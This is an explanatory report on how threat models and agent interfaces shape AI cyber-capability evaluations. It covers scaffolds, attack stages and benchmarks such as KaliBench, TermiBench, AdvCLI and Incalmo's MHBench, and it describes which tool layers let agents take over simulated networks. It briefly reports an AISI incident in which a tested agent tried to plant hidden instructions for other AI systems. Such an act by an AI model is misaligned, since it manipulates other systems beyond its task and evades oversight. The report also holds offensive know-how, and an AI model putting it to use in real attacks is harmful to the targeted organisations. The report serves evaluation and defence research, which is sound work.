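# How threat models and agent access shape AI cyber-capability evaluations

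## What is the threat model of a cyber-capability evaluation?

A cyber-capability evaluation tests how well an AI system can attack computers. The evaluator builds a target, gives the system a goal such as taking over a server, and counts how often it succeeds. AI developers and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run these tests, with developers testing their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers in that industry group use the results. Their safety policies typically call for extra precautions once a model can help people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, or can carry out a whole attack with no human involved.

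Every cyber-capability evaluation is based on a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they start with and what stands in their way. Two evaluators with different threat models can get very different but correct scores for the same AI model on what sounds like the same task.

### The agent and its loop

The system being tested is usually an AI agent, a language model run in a loop where it acts, sees the result and chooses its next action. CAISI similarly describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns to solve a complex problem. A language model alone only produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, finds the action requests in that text, carries them out on a computer and passes the output back to the model. The scaffold also stores the agent's notes.

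*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents the loop as a short algorithm. An attempt starts with a task description and an empty memory. In each round, the model reads the latest output and the memory, then proposes an action. The scaffold executes the action, checks whether the task is solved, and adds the action and its output to the memory. After N rounds (20 by default in these experiments), the scaffold wipes the memory and the agent starts a new attempt, up to k attempts in total.

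Harder tests run much longer, and the record of the agent's work outgrows what the model can read at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) handled this by having the model summarise its earlier work whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The interface is the set of actions the scaffold lets the model take and the format the model must use to call them. Many agents get a shell, a text command line for operating a computer. Access ranges from a shell with administrator rights on a whole machine to only a few fixed functions, with no shell.

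The agent works inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the evaluator's other systems. AISI builds its sandboxes from virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers, according to its *Incident Report* on a test that went wrong in July 2026. The agent is supposed to try to get past the target's defences, such as a firewall in the simulated company, because they are part of the test. The sandbox is a separate barrier that protects the evaluator, and an agent that breaks out of it has gone outside the test.

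### Puzzles, ranges and the stages of an attack

The simplest target is a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle borrowed from human competitions. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the agent connects to a vulnerable server containing a hidden string, the flag, and scores if it returns that string. Grading is trivial because a program only has to compare two pieces of text, but the tasks are less realistic. Ghanem notes that they mostly run on Linux servers, on a flat network where each machine can reach all the others, and seldom include anyone watching for intruders.

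An attack on a real organisation takes longer and passes through stages:

- reconnaissance, finding out which machines, services and people the target has;
- initial access, getting a first foothold on one of its systems;
- privilege escalation, turning a limited account into one with more rights;
- lateral movement, going from one machine to others on the network;
- taking data, copying what the attacker came for out of the network.

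These steps don't always happen in order. An attacker who reaches a new machine usually has to look around again and may need to escalate privileges again. Standard catalogues of these steps include the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to lay out the full sequence for each attack they worry about, then look for the steps that slow attackers down most, where help from an AI model would matter.

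A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an agent can attempt such a multi-step attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and divides the attack into 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The model therefore scores 30% if the evaluator counts finished attacks, or 69% if the evaluator counts finished steps. Neither score covers breaking into the network, because AISI starts these ranges after the attacker has gained access.

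### The parts of the threat model

The threat model for a cyber-capability evaluation has seven parts: the attacker, the goal, the starting access, the interface, the safeguards, the defences and the budget. AISI's later range Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, illustrates them well because AISI disclosed nearly all of its choices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

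The attacker is the person or group whose place the agent takes. Some works describe the attacker explicitly. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) assumes a skilled criminal who wants money, has no state capabilities or inside access, and is limited mainly by the supply of human labour. In Zero Energy, the reader has to infer the attacker from the set-up, which implies someone who has no login details and leaves the agent to work by itself.

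The goal determines what counts as success. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the goal is administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division, which the agent proved by recovering a scrambled form of one administrator's password. This goal is narrow, since an agent could reach it without copying any research files.

Starting access covers the network position, credentials and information the agent has when the test begins. The agents in Zero Energy had a network connection but no credentials. They worked through a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools installed.

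Safeguards are the refusal training and filters that block harmful use in the deployed product, and AISI had them switched off. They differ from defences, which belong to the target. Zero Energy's defences included automated protection software on its machines and a separate workstation for administrators. It had no human or automated security team to respond to an intrusion, and one Windows protection for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in a simulated network.

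The last part of the threat model is the budget of tokens, time and attempts. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The budget can also cover preparation. Wei and colleagues assume an attacker who uses computing power to improve the agent, for instance by retraining the model on its own successful attempts or by having it rewrite its scaffold's workflow. Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor raised their agent's performance on a set of beginner-level puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting level.

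Ordinary threat modelling, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, covers the attacker's skills, tools, resources and intentions. Testing an agent involves further choices that don't arise with a human attacker. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, lists scaffold design and sandbox configuration among the extra issues that agent tests raise. CAISI recommends that each benchmark standardise what agents are allowed to do, so that results from different evaluators are easier to compare.

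### The other meaning of the phrase

Much of the literature on AI agents uses "threat model" differently, to mean a description of who might attack the agent. The standard example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping an agent will follow them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such attackers by their position relative to the system, knowledge of it, goal and persistence. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 77 papers that state how much access the attacker has to the underlying model. In 52% of those papers the attacker can only query the model, and in another 27% the attacker needs no access to it.

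In that research the agent is the victim and a good result is a failed attack, whereas in a cyber-capability evaluation the agent is the attacker. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) makes the same distinction when comparing earlier surveys, most of which cover only attacks against agents. The two subjects sometimes overlap. In the July 2026 incident, AISI found that an agent being tested had tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might pick them up, so prompt injection was one of the attacker's techniques.

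### What a score measures

For a given task, the quantity that an evaluation estimates can be written as

s(M; I, A, D, B)

This is the probability that model M completes the task through interface I, from starting access A, against defences D and within budget B. M includes the model's safeguards, so the same model with its filters on and off counts as two values of M. The goal has no separate variable because it defines the task. The attacker has none either, but the evaluator chooses I, A and B with a particular attacker in mind.

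Evaluators estimate s by running the agent n times and dividing the number of successes by n. The estimate is rough when n is small. For example, 3 successes in 10 runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true probability from about 7% to 65%. M must also refer to an exact model version. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a saved state from later in the model's development), and it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one has a higher success rate than the earlier one, which finished 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, and this is stronger evidence that the two checkpoints differ.

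A published score is measured with I, A, D and B each held at one setting, and the same model can score differently under other settings. McFadyen and colleagues call benchmark scores "protocol-dependent" for this reason, and they measured the dependence on B directly. They plotted the share of runs that had succeeded by the time the agent had used a given number of tokens. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the success rates of all ten models were still rising when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, which had a cap of 100 million, the same was true of three of the five models. A single score for any of those models therefore depends on the token limit at which it was measured.

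The number of attempts matters as much. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Whether an attacker would get five attempts depends on the target. Wei and colleagues separate environments that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to their own machine, from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. They set k to 1 for the second kind.

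A score for the model itself could be defined as the highest s that any interface and budget would produce. Nobody can observe that maximum, and each test estimates something below it, so evaluators put work into elicitation, using prompts, tools, attempts and budget to bring out what a model can do. Even the maximum would depend on A and D, since no agent has a success rate against networks in general. A test gives a lower bound on the maximum only if A and D were what the evaluator believed. This condition was not quite met in Zero Energy, where a misconfigured router let the agents reach internal services that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The runs therefore measured s for a better starting position than AISI intended.

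Also, s does not involve a human attacker. Uplift is how much higher a given attacker's success rate is with the AI than without it, and estimating it takes a different experiment.

### One task, specified twice

Suppose an agent is given the task "recover a file from a company server" and succeeds if it hands over the file's contents. Here are two invented examples of how the rest of the task could be specified.

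| | Outsider | Assistant inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal group using an AI model | The company's own AI assistant, acting beyond its remit or on a dishonest employee's orders |
| Interface I | A shell with administrator rights on an attack machine | Three functions: search documents, open a document, message a colleague |
| Starting access A | The company's public web address, no credentials | An ordinary staff account that has no right to open the file |
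| Safeguards (in M) | Off | On, as in the deployed product |
| Defences D | Firewall, updated software, intrusion monitoring | File permissions, a log of every function call |
| Budget B | 100 million tokens, ten attempts | 200 function calls, one attempt |

The outsider version tests whether a model with an attacker's usual equipment can break into this company and get the file out. It involves all five stages, and the agent can write its own tools if those on the machine are inadequate. The assistant version tests whether this product, with these permissions, can obtain a file it should not have. The agent starts with initial access, and its reconnaissance is limited to searching documents. It cannot scan the network or run a program, but it can find a copy that somebody left in an open folder or persuade a colleague to send one.

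Suppose the model scores 0.6 in the outsider version and 0.05 in the assistant version. The 0.05 doesn't show that the model is weak at attacking networks, because the agent had no means to try. The 0.6 also doesn't predict how well the model would do as the assistant. The ranking could even reverse at a company with a good firewall and careless file permissions, where the outsider might fail every time while the assistant quickly finds the file.

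The gap between 0.6 and 0.05 also wouldn't show which choice caused it, because the two versions differ in everything except the file. To isolate the cause, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time, for example by moving only the outsider's attack machine inside the network. AISI plans a comparison like this. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of Zero Energy will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The inside start is an example of assumed compromise, where the attacker can already reach internal systems when the test begins.

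## What does each kind of agent interface ask of the model?

Every step of an attack involves choosing a program, writing the command, running it, reading the output and remembering what it showed. The interface determines how much of this work the model does and how much the scaffold or a person does for it.

### Six interfaces, from narrow to broad

The narrowest arrangement is a chat in which the model cannot act. It writes a command, and a person types it into a computer and pastes the output back. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran an early version of PentestGPT this way. PentestGPT is a program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator ran the commands the model proposed, returned all the output including errors, and described the screen when a step needed a graphical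 program, but never chose an action or corrected the plan. The model therefore had to supply the plan and every command. If the operator had quietly fixed mistakes, the test would have measured the person and the model together.

A narrow interface offers only a fixed list of functions, each with a name, a description and some parameters, such as an address. The model picks a function and fills in the values, and prewritten code does the rest. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, built such functions for 38 security tools, so the model doesn't need to know the syntax of each tool's options. Some scaffolds also let the model write a short program that calls the functions in a loop. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, call this programmatic tool calling. It can save calls, but the program still can't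 do anything outside the list.

With a shell that runs one command at a time, the model can use any program on the machine, but it has to supply the exact text of each command. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* describes such a tool in Inspect, the institute's software for building evaluations. Each call opens a fresh session, so a change of folder in one call has no effect on the next, and the model has to repeat any setup a command depends on. A single call can still contain several commands. When Mak and colleagues gave agents only a shell for work in a simulated software company, the median call contained four.

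An interactive terminal keeps its state between calls, so the model can respond when a program prompts for a password. But the model also has to keep track of what is running and how long it takes. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such scaffold, Terminus. The model sends keystrokes, sets a number of seconds to wait, and then reads whatever is on the screen. If the command is still running, the model has to send an empty keystroke and wait again. With Inspect's interactive shell, the model may also need several calls to collect the output of one command, according to UK AISI's *inspect ai.tool*, a reference page for the software.

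Full machine access adds administrator rights over the whole computer, including the right to install software and use its network. The model can extend its own interface by installing or writing missing tools, but it also has to work out what is missing and get it running. Agents in ordinary use already have much of this access. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) traces how agents gained control of files, processes, networking and package loading within about three years, and argues that five widely used agents now occupy the position of an operating system. Access to the public internet is a separate setting.

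On a graphical desktop, the model receives screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard actions, such as a click at a given pixel. It has to find the right button and remember where it is in a sequence of menus, though the applications give it the same menus, defaults and warnings they give a human. The feedback is also harder to use than a shell's. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) explains that a shell returns text and an exit code, a number that marks success or failure, whereas a screenshot is only an image. But a desktop lets the model do more. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing, finds that screenshots let agents follow how a web application's pages and processes fit together, which traditional security tools handle poorly. A desktop with a terminal window also includes everything a shell can do.

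### Breadth and abstraction

The list above runs roughly in order of breadth, the range of actions an interface makes possible. Interfaces also differ in abstraction, meaning how much of the work one action does. An evaluator can set breadth and abstraction separately:

| | One action does little | One action does a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible actions | Functions that test one port or fetch one page | Functions that scan a network or take over a host |
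| Many possible actions | A shell with basic utilities, or a graphical desktop | A shell on a machine with automated attack software |

A high-level action layer is a narrow interface in which each function carries out a whole stage of an attack. The research system Incalmo uses one.

A narrow interface can therefore make a task impossible or much easier, and at either extreme, strong and weak models score about the same. If no sequence of the interface's actions reaches the goal, s(M; I, A, D, B) is 0 for every model. If one function performs the whole task, s is close to 1 for any model that can call it.

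Missing actions can greatly reduce an agent's success rate, even in ordinary office software. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found that a fixed layer of application commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks in a set of desktop tasks, and that adding the missing commands raised the best agent's success rate from 48.2% to 69.3%.

High abstraction helps because it leaves the model fewer chances to make an error. Suppose each action is correct with probability 0.95 and a stage fails after any error. A stage of 20 actions then succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20), while a stage of four actions succeeds about 81% of the time. Agents often notice and repair their errors, so real success rates fall more slowly as the number of actions grows.

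The word "shell" in an evaluation report doesn't specify the level of abstraction, which depends on the programs installed on the machine. Lovelace and colleagues dealt with this by banning vulnerability scanners that run most of an assessment by themselves. Their agents had a command line and could use a specialised tool once they had found a particular weakness to try it on.

An interface's breadth also depends on how the evaluator enforces its limits. Zhou and colleagues told their agents in the prompt to use the shell only for certain purposes, which was enough for comparing office tasks. By the classic criteria, a security boundary must be impossible to bypass, tamperproof and verifiable, and *Ring-0 by Default* points out that rules in a prompt meet none of these. An agent that is trying to break into something may well ignore such a rule, so an interface is only reliably narrow if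 the scaffold rejects every action outside the limits.

An agent's starting access includes information about the target, which can matter as much as the tools. With the same tools, agents in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) located and confirmed a planted vulnerability in 67.0% of runs when they could read the target's source code and in 32.7% when they could not.

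### Finding a host's services in three ways

Suppose the agent has to list the services on one host in a test network. A host is a computer on a network, and it may offer services such as a web server, a database or remote login, each listening on a numbered port. This small, harmless step shows how the division of work changes with the interface.

With a shell, the model has to know that a scanning program such as Nmap does this job. It writes `nmap -sV 10.0.0.5`, where `-sV` makes Nmap identify the software behind each open port, and then reads the results as a text table. By default, Nmap scans only the 1,000 most common ports, so it misses services on unusual ports unless the model specifies a wider range.

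A low-level function might be `check_port(host, port)`, which reports whether one port is open and returns the first line of text the service sends. The model has no syntax to remember, but it has to choose the ports, call the function for each one, identify each service from that line and compile the list. Covering Nmap's default range would take 1,000 calls, five times the budget of the company assistant in the earlier example.

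With a high-level action such as `discover_services(host)`, the model only has to decide to look and supply the address. The function returns a finished list of ports, services and versions. Its author has already chosen the port range, so no model can use the function to find a service on a port outside that range.

The same four kinds of error are possible in all three cases, but they take different forms:

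| Error | Shell | Low-level function | High-level action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Runs a program that searches for web folders | Fetches a web page when it should test ports | Calls a later stage too early |
| Wrong argument | Misspells an option or leaves out the port range | Tests the wrong ports | Gives the wrong address |
| Misread output | Takes one service for another | Misinterprets a greeting | Accepts a wrong label from the function |
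| Lost context | Loses an open port among pages of output | Loses track of which ports it has tested | Scans the same host again |

Researchers have seen most of these in practice. In *HackWorld*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found agents that missed services because they ran Nmap without specifying ports or asking for versions. Their agents also frequently mistook a browser-based remote desktop for an ordinary one and tried to connect with the wrong program. *MazeRunner* (2026) includes forgotten open ports in its classification of failures. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes an agent that lost track of which machine it was on and searched its own attack machine for the target's flag.

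Deng and colleagues estimated how common such errors are by sorting 200 failed runs from five older penetration-testing systems. A missing tool or incorrect syntax explained 26% of the failures, misread output or missing knowledge 16%, and forgotten information 18%. The remaining 40% were planning failures, such as committing to one route too early or never moving from reconnaissance to attack.

Better tools mainly help with the first two groups. When Deng and colleagues added tool documentation to PentestGPT, its score on 104 web tasks rose from 27% to 38%. But on a simulated Windows network of five machines, 79% of failures were of kinds that better tools do not fix.

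Lovelace and colleagues reached a similar view in a different way. They added a record of everything the agent had already explored, but it did not improve outcomes. In the stalled runs they reviewed, the agent usually had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a plan. A high-level action layer could help, but only by doing some of the planning itself.

### Scoring the command line alone

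A failed attack rarely shows which of these errors mattered most, because it combines planning, typing and reading. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tests only the writing of commands. It has 5,000 requests in plain English, each paired with a correct command for one of 1,642 tools in Kali Linux. The model answers each request with a single command. A program splits the answer into the tool's name, its options and its positional arguments (values whose meaning depends on their order), then compares each part with the correct command without running anything.

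Each model faced the requests in three settings. In the unrestricted setting it saw only the request. In the restricted setting it also saw 20 tool names, one of them correct. In the hinted setting it had the documentation for those tools as well. These are the averages over 24 configurations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

| Setting | Correct tool | Options (F1) | Positional arguments (F1) | Whole command correct |
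|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 72.0% | 45.1% | 61.1% | 22.3% |
| Restricted | 95.2% | 48.7% | 68.2% | 28.3% |
| Hinted | 94.6% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 73.1% |

The F1 score falls when the model leaves out something in the reference or adds something not in it. The short list of names nearly eliminated wrong tool choices but raised the share of fully correct commands by only 6 percentage points. Documentation raised it by another 45 points, so the main difficulty is constructing the arguments, especially the options. Models invented options that did not exist, mixed up long and short forms, and wrote a singular where the tool required a plural.

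Stronger proprietary models did better in the unrestricted setting, though refusals affected their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol got 61.7% of all commands right. Claude Opus 5 got 59.9% right on the requests it answered, but it answered only 3,675 of the 5,000, which lowered its overall score to 44.0%. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to the providers' safety restrictions. The overall score measures the product with its safeguards, while the 59.9% is closer to the model's skill, although the requests it answered may have been easier than the rest.

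KaliBench probably understates what the same models can do with a real shell. An agent in a loop sees the error message after a bad command and can print the tool's help page, which moves it from the unrestricted setting to something like the hinted one. Exact matching also marks a command wrong if it does the same job with a different tool. Li and colleagues note that the hinted setting approximates an interface made of functions with documented parameters. An agent with a shell can therefore look up much of the information such an interface supplies, though this takes extra steps.

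### Counting only a working shell

Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shell or Nothing*, went to the other extreme and scored only the end result. In their benchmark, TermiBench, the agent succeeds if it obtains a working shell on the target. It starts with a range of network addresses and no hints about what is there. Each target host runs one service with a real, publicly documented vulnerability, alongside zero, one, three, five or seven distractor services. The full benchmark has 510 hosts, built from 30 vulnerabilities in 25 services.

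Mai and colleagues tested three systems on 230 of the hosts, with five attempts per host, and counted a host as solved if any attempt worked. An automated version of PentestGPT obtained no shells with any of four models. VulnBot, another existing system, obtained at most 15. TermiAgent, which they built themselves, obtained 91 to 131, depending on the model. VulnBot had looked more capable on an older set of capture-the-flag tasks, where it solved up to 9 of 33.

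Much of TermiAgent's advantage may come from its high level of abstraction. It has a library of ready-made exploits, programs that take advantage of known vulnerabilities. The library contains 1,378 exploits packaged from public code, with usage manuals, and 1,077 from the established collection Metasploit. The model has to identify the service and pick an exploit, but seldom has to write one. With GPT-5 as the model, VulnBot obtained 3 shells and TermiAgent obtained 91. TermiAgent also had a different memory system, so the difference can't be attributed to the library alone. Still, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B obtained 131 shells through TermiAgent, more than GPT-5 did, which suggests that much of the skill came from the software around the model.

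An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for plausible but useless partial results, but it also hides progress. In the tests by Lovelace and colleagues, the older, human-operated system never finished two of its three targets but completed about half of the steps on them. TermiBench would have given it zero for both. TermiBench's results also describe models from 2025, so the low scores of the older systems are a poor guide to current agents.

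### Operating through the screen

*HackWorld* tested agents that use a graphical interface on 36 web puzzles. The agents worked on a Kali Linux desktop and had 30 steps to find each flag. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 4 puzzles (11.1%). With 100 steps, it solved 6. These models are now old, so the benchmark's design is more informative than its scores.

Ren and colleagues varied only what the agent saw: a plain screenshot, a screenshot with a text description of its elements, or a screenshot with its separate regions marked. Success rates did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that planning and tool use limited the agents more than vision did. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because there were so few successes that only a very large effect would have shown up. The scoring rule also accepted flags with up to five wrong characters because agents misread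 text in screenshots, a problem that agents with a shell don't have.

### When the product is the object of study

So far, evaluators have used the interface to find out what a model can do. When a product has a fixed set of tools, such as the company assistant with three functions, the interface is part of what the evaluator wants to test. Replacing the functions with a shell would produce a higher score, but for a system nobody has deployed. The evaluator can still vary the requests and the number of attempts, but keeps I as it is in the product and leaves the safeguards in M on.

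Several benchmarks take this approach to computer-use agents, which operate a computer on a user's behalf. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, OS-Harm (2025) has 150 tasks on a simulated desktop with email, code editors and browsers. The tasks cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection and harmful behaviour by the model itself. Leading models complied with many of the misuse requests even though no one tried to get around their safeguards. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces OS-BLIND, which uses a similar desktop but starts from instructions that look harmless. An action counts as harmful if it breaks typical usage policies or compromises security, privacy or data.

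AdvCLI, a benchmark of command-line agents, is closer to a cyber-capability evaluation. The attacker in *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an employee or other authorised user who can only type requests to an agent on a workstation. The agent has a shell, and the simulated company has two more machines. The 140 tasks consist of 40 plain malicious requests, 74 that also specify an attack technique, and 26 complete multi-stage attacks. A program checks whether the requested effect occurred.

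Luo and colleagues report how often agents began to act and how often they achieved the malicious goal, which helps separate unwillingness from inability. Averaged over all agents and types of task, the rates were 52% and 30%. For complete attacks, they were 40% and 19%. A single tool call counts as beginning to act, so the first rate also includes agents that looked around and then refused.

The results depend on the product as much as on the model. Cursor, a coding software company, offers a command-line agent and an editor with a built-in agent. When both used Claude Opus 4.1, the command-line agent completed 46 of the 74 technique tasks and the editor completed 29. On the 40 plain requests, the command-line agent completed 6 and the editor completed 9. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the difference on the plain requests could easily be chance.

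Luo and colleagues then connected a package of professional penetration-testing tools to the editor, this time running Claude Sonnet 4. The share of complete attacks that succeeded rose by 54 percentage points. Evaluators therefore need to repeat their evaluation of a product with limited tools whenever its owner, or a user with permission to install extensions, adds another tool.

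## How much does the score change when only the interface changes?

The clearest evidence comes from comparisons that change only the interface, I, in s(M; I, A, D, B). In one, a new interface raised the number of simulated networks where an agent succeeded from 3 to 37 out of 40. Newer models can do more with a plain shell, so the effect is now smaller, but it hasn't disappeared.

### How Incalmo divides the work

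Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made this comparison in *Incalmo*. They first tried existing attack systems on ten networks, and almost none made progress. PentestGPT, which relied on a person to type in its commands, stopped after at most six commands. The best system was a shell with a prompt that the researchers had written with an expert at an AI company.

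They then read this shell agent's logs for the two networks where it had done best. Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of its commands were unrelated to any step of the attack. It carried out 6–41% of the relevant steps incorrectly. It also tended to control a captured machine by repeating the original exploit for every command, which became unreliable as the chain of machines grew. Its record also filled up with raw output. In one run of 108 commands, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

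Incalmo is a high-level action layer designed around these failures. The model decides which stage of the attack comes next, and prewritten software works out the commands. The model expresses its decisions as short Python functions that call five tasks:

| Task | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Runs scanning programs to find vulnerable services |
| Move laterally | Selects and runs a ready-made exploit against another host |
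| Escalate privileges | Selects and runs an exploit that gives more rights on a captured host |
| Find information | Searches common folders for data and credentials |
| Exfiltrate data | Finds the shortest route back to the attacker's machine and copies the data out |

Singer and colleagues call the program that carries out each task a "task agent", but in the main experiments these programs contain no language model. They take their exploits from Incalmo's library or from Metasploit.

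Three services keep track of the attack. The first is a database of every host, service and credential found so far, which the model can query. The second searches this database for possible routes to a given host. The third is a command-and-control server, which maintains a connection to each captured host so later commands don't depend on the original exploit.

One of the test networks imitates the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, where attackers got in through a web server with a known flaw and found a file of passwords that opened 48 databases. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 ordered a scan, which found two vulnerable web servers. It took over both, found nothing useful on the first, and found the credentials on the second. It then used them to copy the contents of all 48 databases. This took 54 minutes, and the model did not write an exploit or read the raw output of a scan.

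### What the researchers counted as success

The 40 networks, each with 22 to 50 hosts, form a benchmark called MHBench. Singer and colleagues designed ten of them by hand, based on reports of real breaches and on common network layouts, and generated the other 30 with a program. Each network has between 2 and 48 targets, which they call critical assets. These are data to copy or hosts to control.

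Both systems used Sonnet 4 and had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. A system succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one critical asset in at least one of the five trials. The researchers also recorded how consistently each system succeeded and how much it obtained:

| Result | Networks with Incalmo | Networks with a shell and expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one trial | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
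| At least one asset in every trial | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the assets, all trials combined | 21 | 0 |
| All of the assets, all trials combined | 9 | 0 |

The definition of success is generous, since an agent that obtains an asset in only 20% of its trials would still succeed on about two networks in three. But the gap is also large when trials are counted individually. With Incalmo, all five trials succeeded on 28 networks and at least one succeeded on nine others, so at least 149 of the 200 trials succeeded, or about 75%. The shell agent succeeded on three networks, but never in all five trials, so at most 12 of its 200 trials succeeded, or 6%.

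### Which parts of Incalmo raised the score

Incalmo differs from a shell in several ways, so Singer and colleagues removed parts of it and reran ten of the networks with ten models. The complete system succeeded on 6 to 9 of these networks, depending on the model.

In one variant, the model kept the five tasks but could no longer query the database or the route finder, although the task software still could. Scores fell by 1 to 5 networks, depending on the model.

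Another variant kept those services but replaced the five tasks with 19 predefined low-level actions, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit. All ten models failed on all ten networks. The 19 actions mirror the ones that the task software uses, so the models had nearly the same building blocks as before but failed to put them together.

The best shell agents did better than this variant, succeeding on two of the same ten networks. The variant combined low-level actions with a narrow interface, so a model couldn't write its own command when no action fitted.

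The interface also mattered more than the size of the model. Small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on 9 of the 10 networks with Incalmo, while larger models from the same companies succeeded on 2 with a shell. All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. They don't include OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5, because safeguards in the public version stopped those models from carrying out attacks.

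### Planning skill and end-to-end skill

A high score with Incalmo shows that a model can plan an attack, but not that it could carry one out alone, because Incalmo's ready-made code finds the weaknesses, runs the exploits and maintains control of the captured hosts.

Singer and colleagues tested this on three networks by replacing the task software with language-model agents, which had up to ten interactions to complete each task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks when it did the planning and performed all five tasks, but succeeded on all three when it took over only lateral movement and ordinary software did the rest. The model could therefore perform at least one difficult stage by itself, but not the whole sequence.

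The planning still matters. Caldera, an established attack program with more than 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model, made no progress on the same ten networks and often attacked its own machine. Its actions differ from Incalmo's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, but it suggests that a large library of actions is of little use without a good way to choose among them.

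Most of the remaining failures with Incalmo were also planning failures. In some runs the model obtained one asset and stopped, though a query would have shown it further routes. The three networks it never solved required a second scan from inside, and the model didn't seem to account for how scan results could change with position.

Incalmo's tool library also limits how far the result generalizes. In its first post about the toolkit in 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that some of the tools were made with these test scenarios in mind and that attacks on real networks would require new ones. MHBench contains only known vulnerabilities and has no defenders. A score of 37 out of 40 therefore applies to undefended networks whose weaknesses the library already covers.

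### Adding typed tools to a shell

Incalmo replaces the shell. Deng and colleagues instead started with a shell and added one component at a time, ending with their full system, PentestGPT v2. They used the same model throughout, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, on three sets of targets:

| Configuration | Web tasks solved (of 104) | Single machines taken over (of 13) | Hosts taken over in a Windows network (of 5) |
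|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With typed tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With a search planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

A typed tool is a function that checks its inputs before running and returns structured results instead of raw text. The typed tools added 14 percentage points to the score on the web tasks, which usually take one to three steps, but nothing on the five-host network, where a successful attack links five to ten steps. This gain isn't due only to the interface, because the same component also looks up documentation and includes routines that combine several tools.

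Progress on the network came from the planner and the memory. The planner estimates the difficulty of each possible route from four signals: the number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, how full the model's context is, and how often earlier attempts on that route worked. It abandons routes that look too hard. On one machine, the original PentestGPT obtained a scrambled password and made 47 failed attempts to crack it. The new version stopped trying to crack it and found another way to log in. Across the 13 machines, the old version took an average of 12.4 steps on a route before switching to another, and the new version took 5.1.

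Typed tools did not help with a network attack, while Incalmo's tasks helped a lot, probably because Incalmo takes over more of the work. A typed tool makes one program easier to use, but the model still has to link the programs together and keep track of what it has found. An Incalmo task covers a whole stage, and the services store the results. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models and networks, and five hosts is a small test.

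### Two comparisons from 2024

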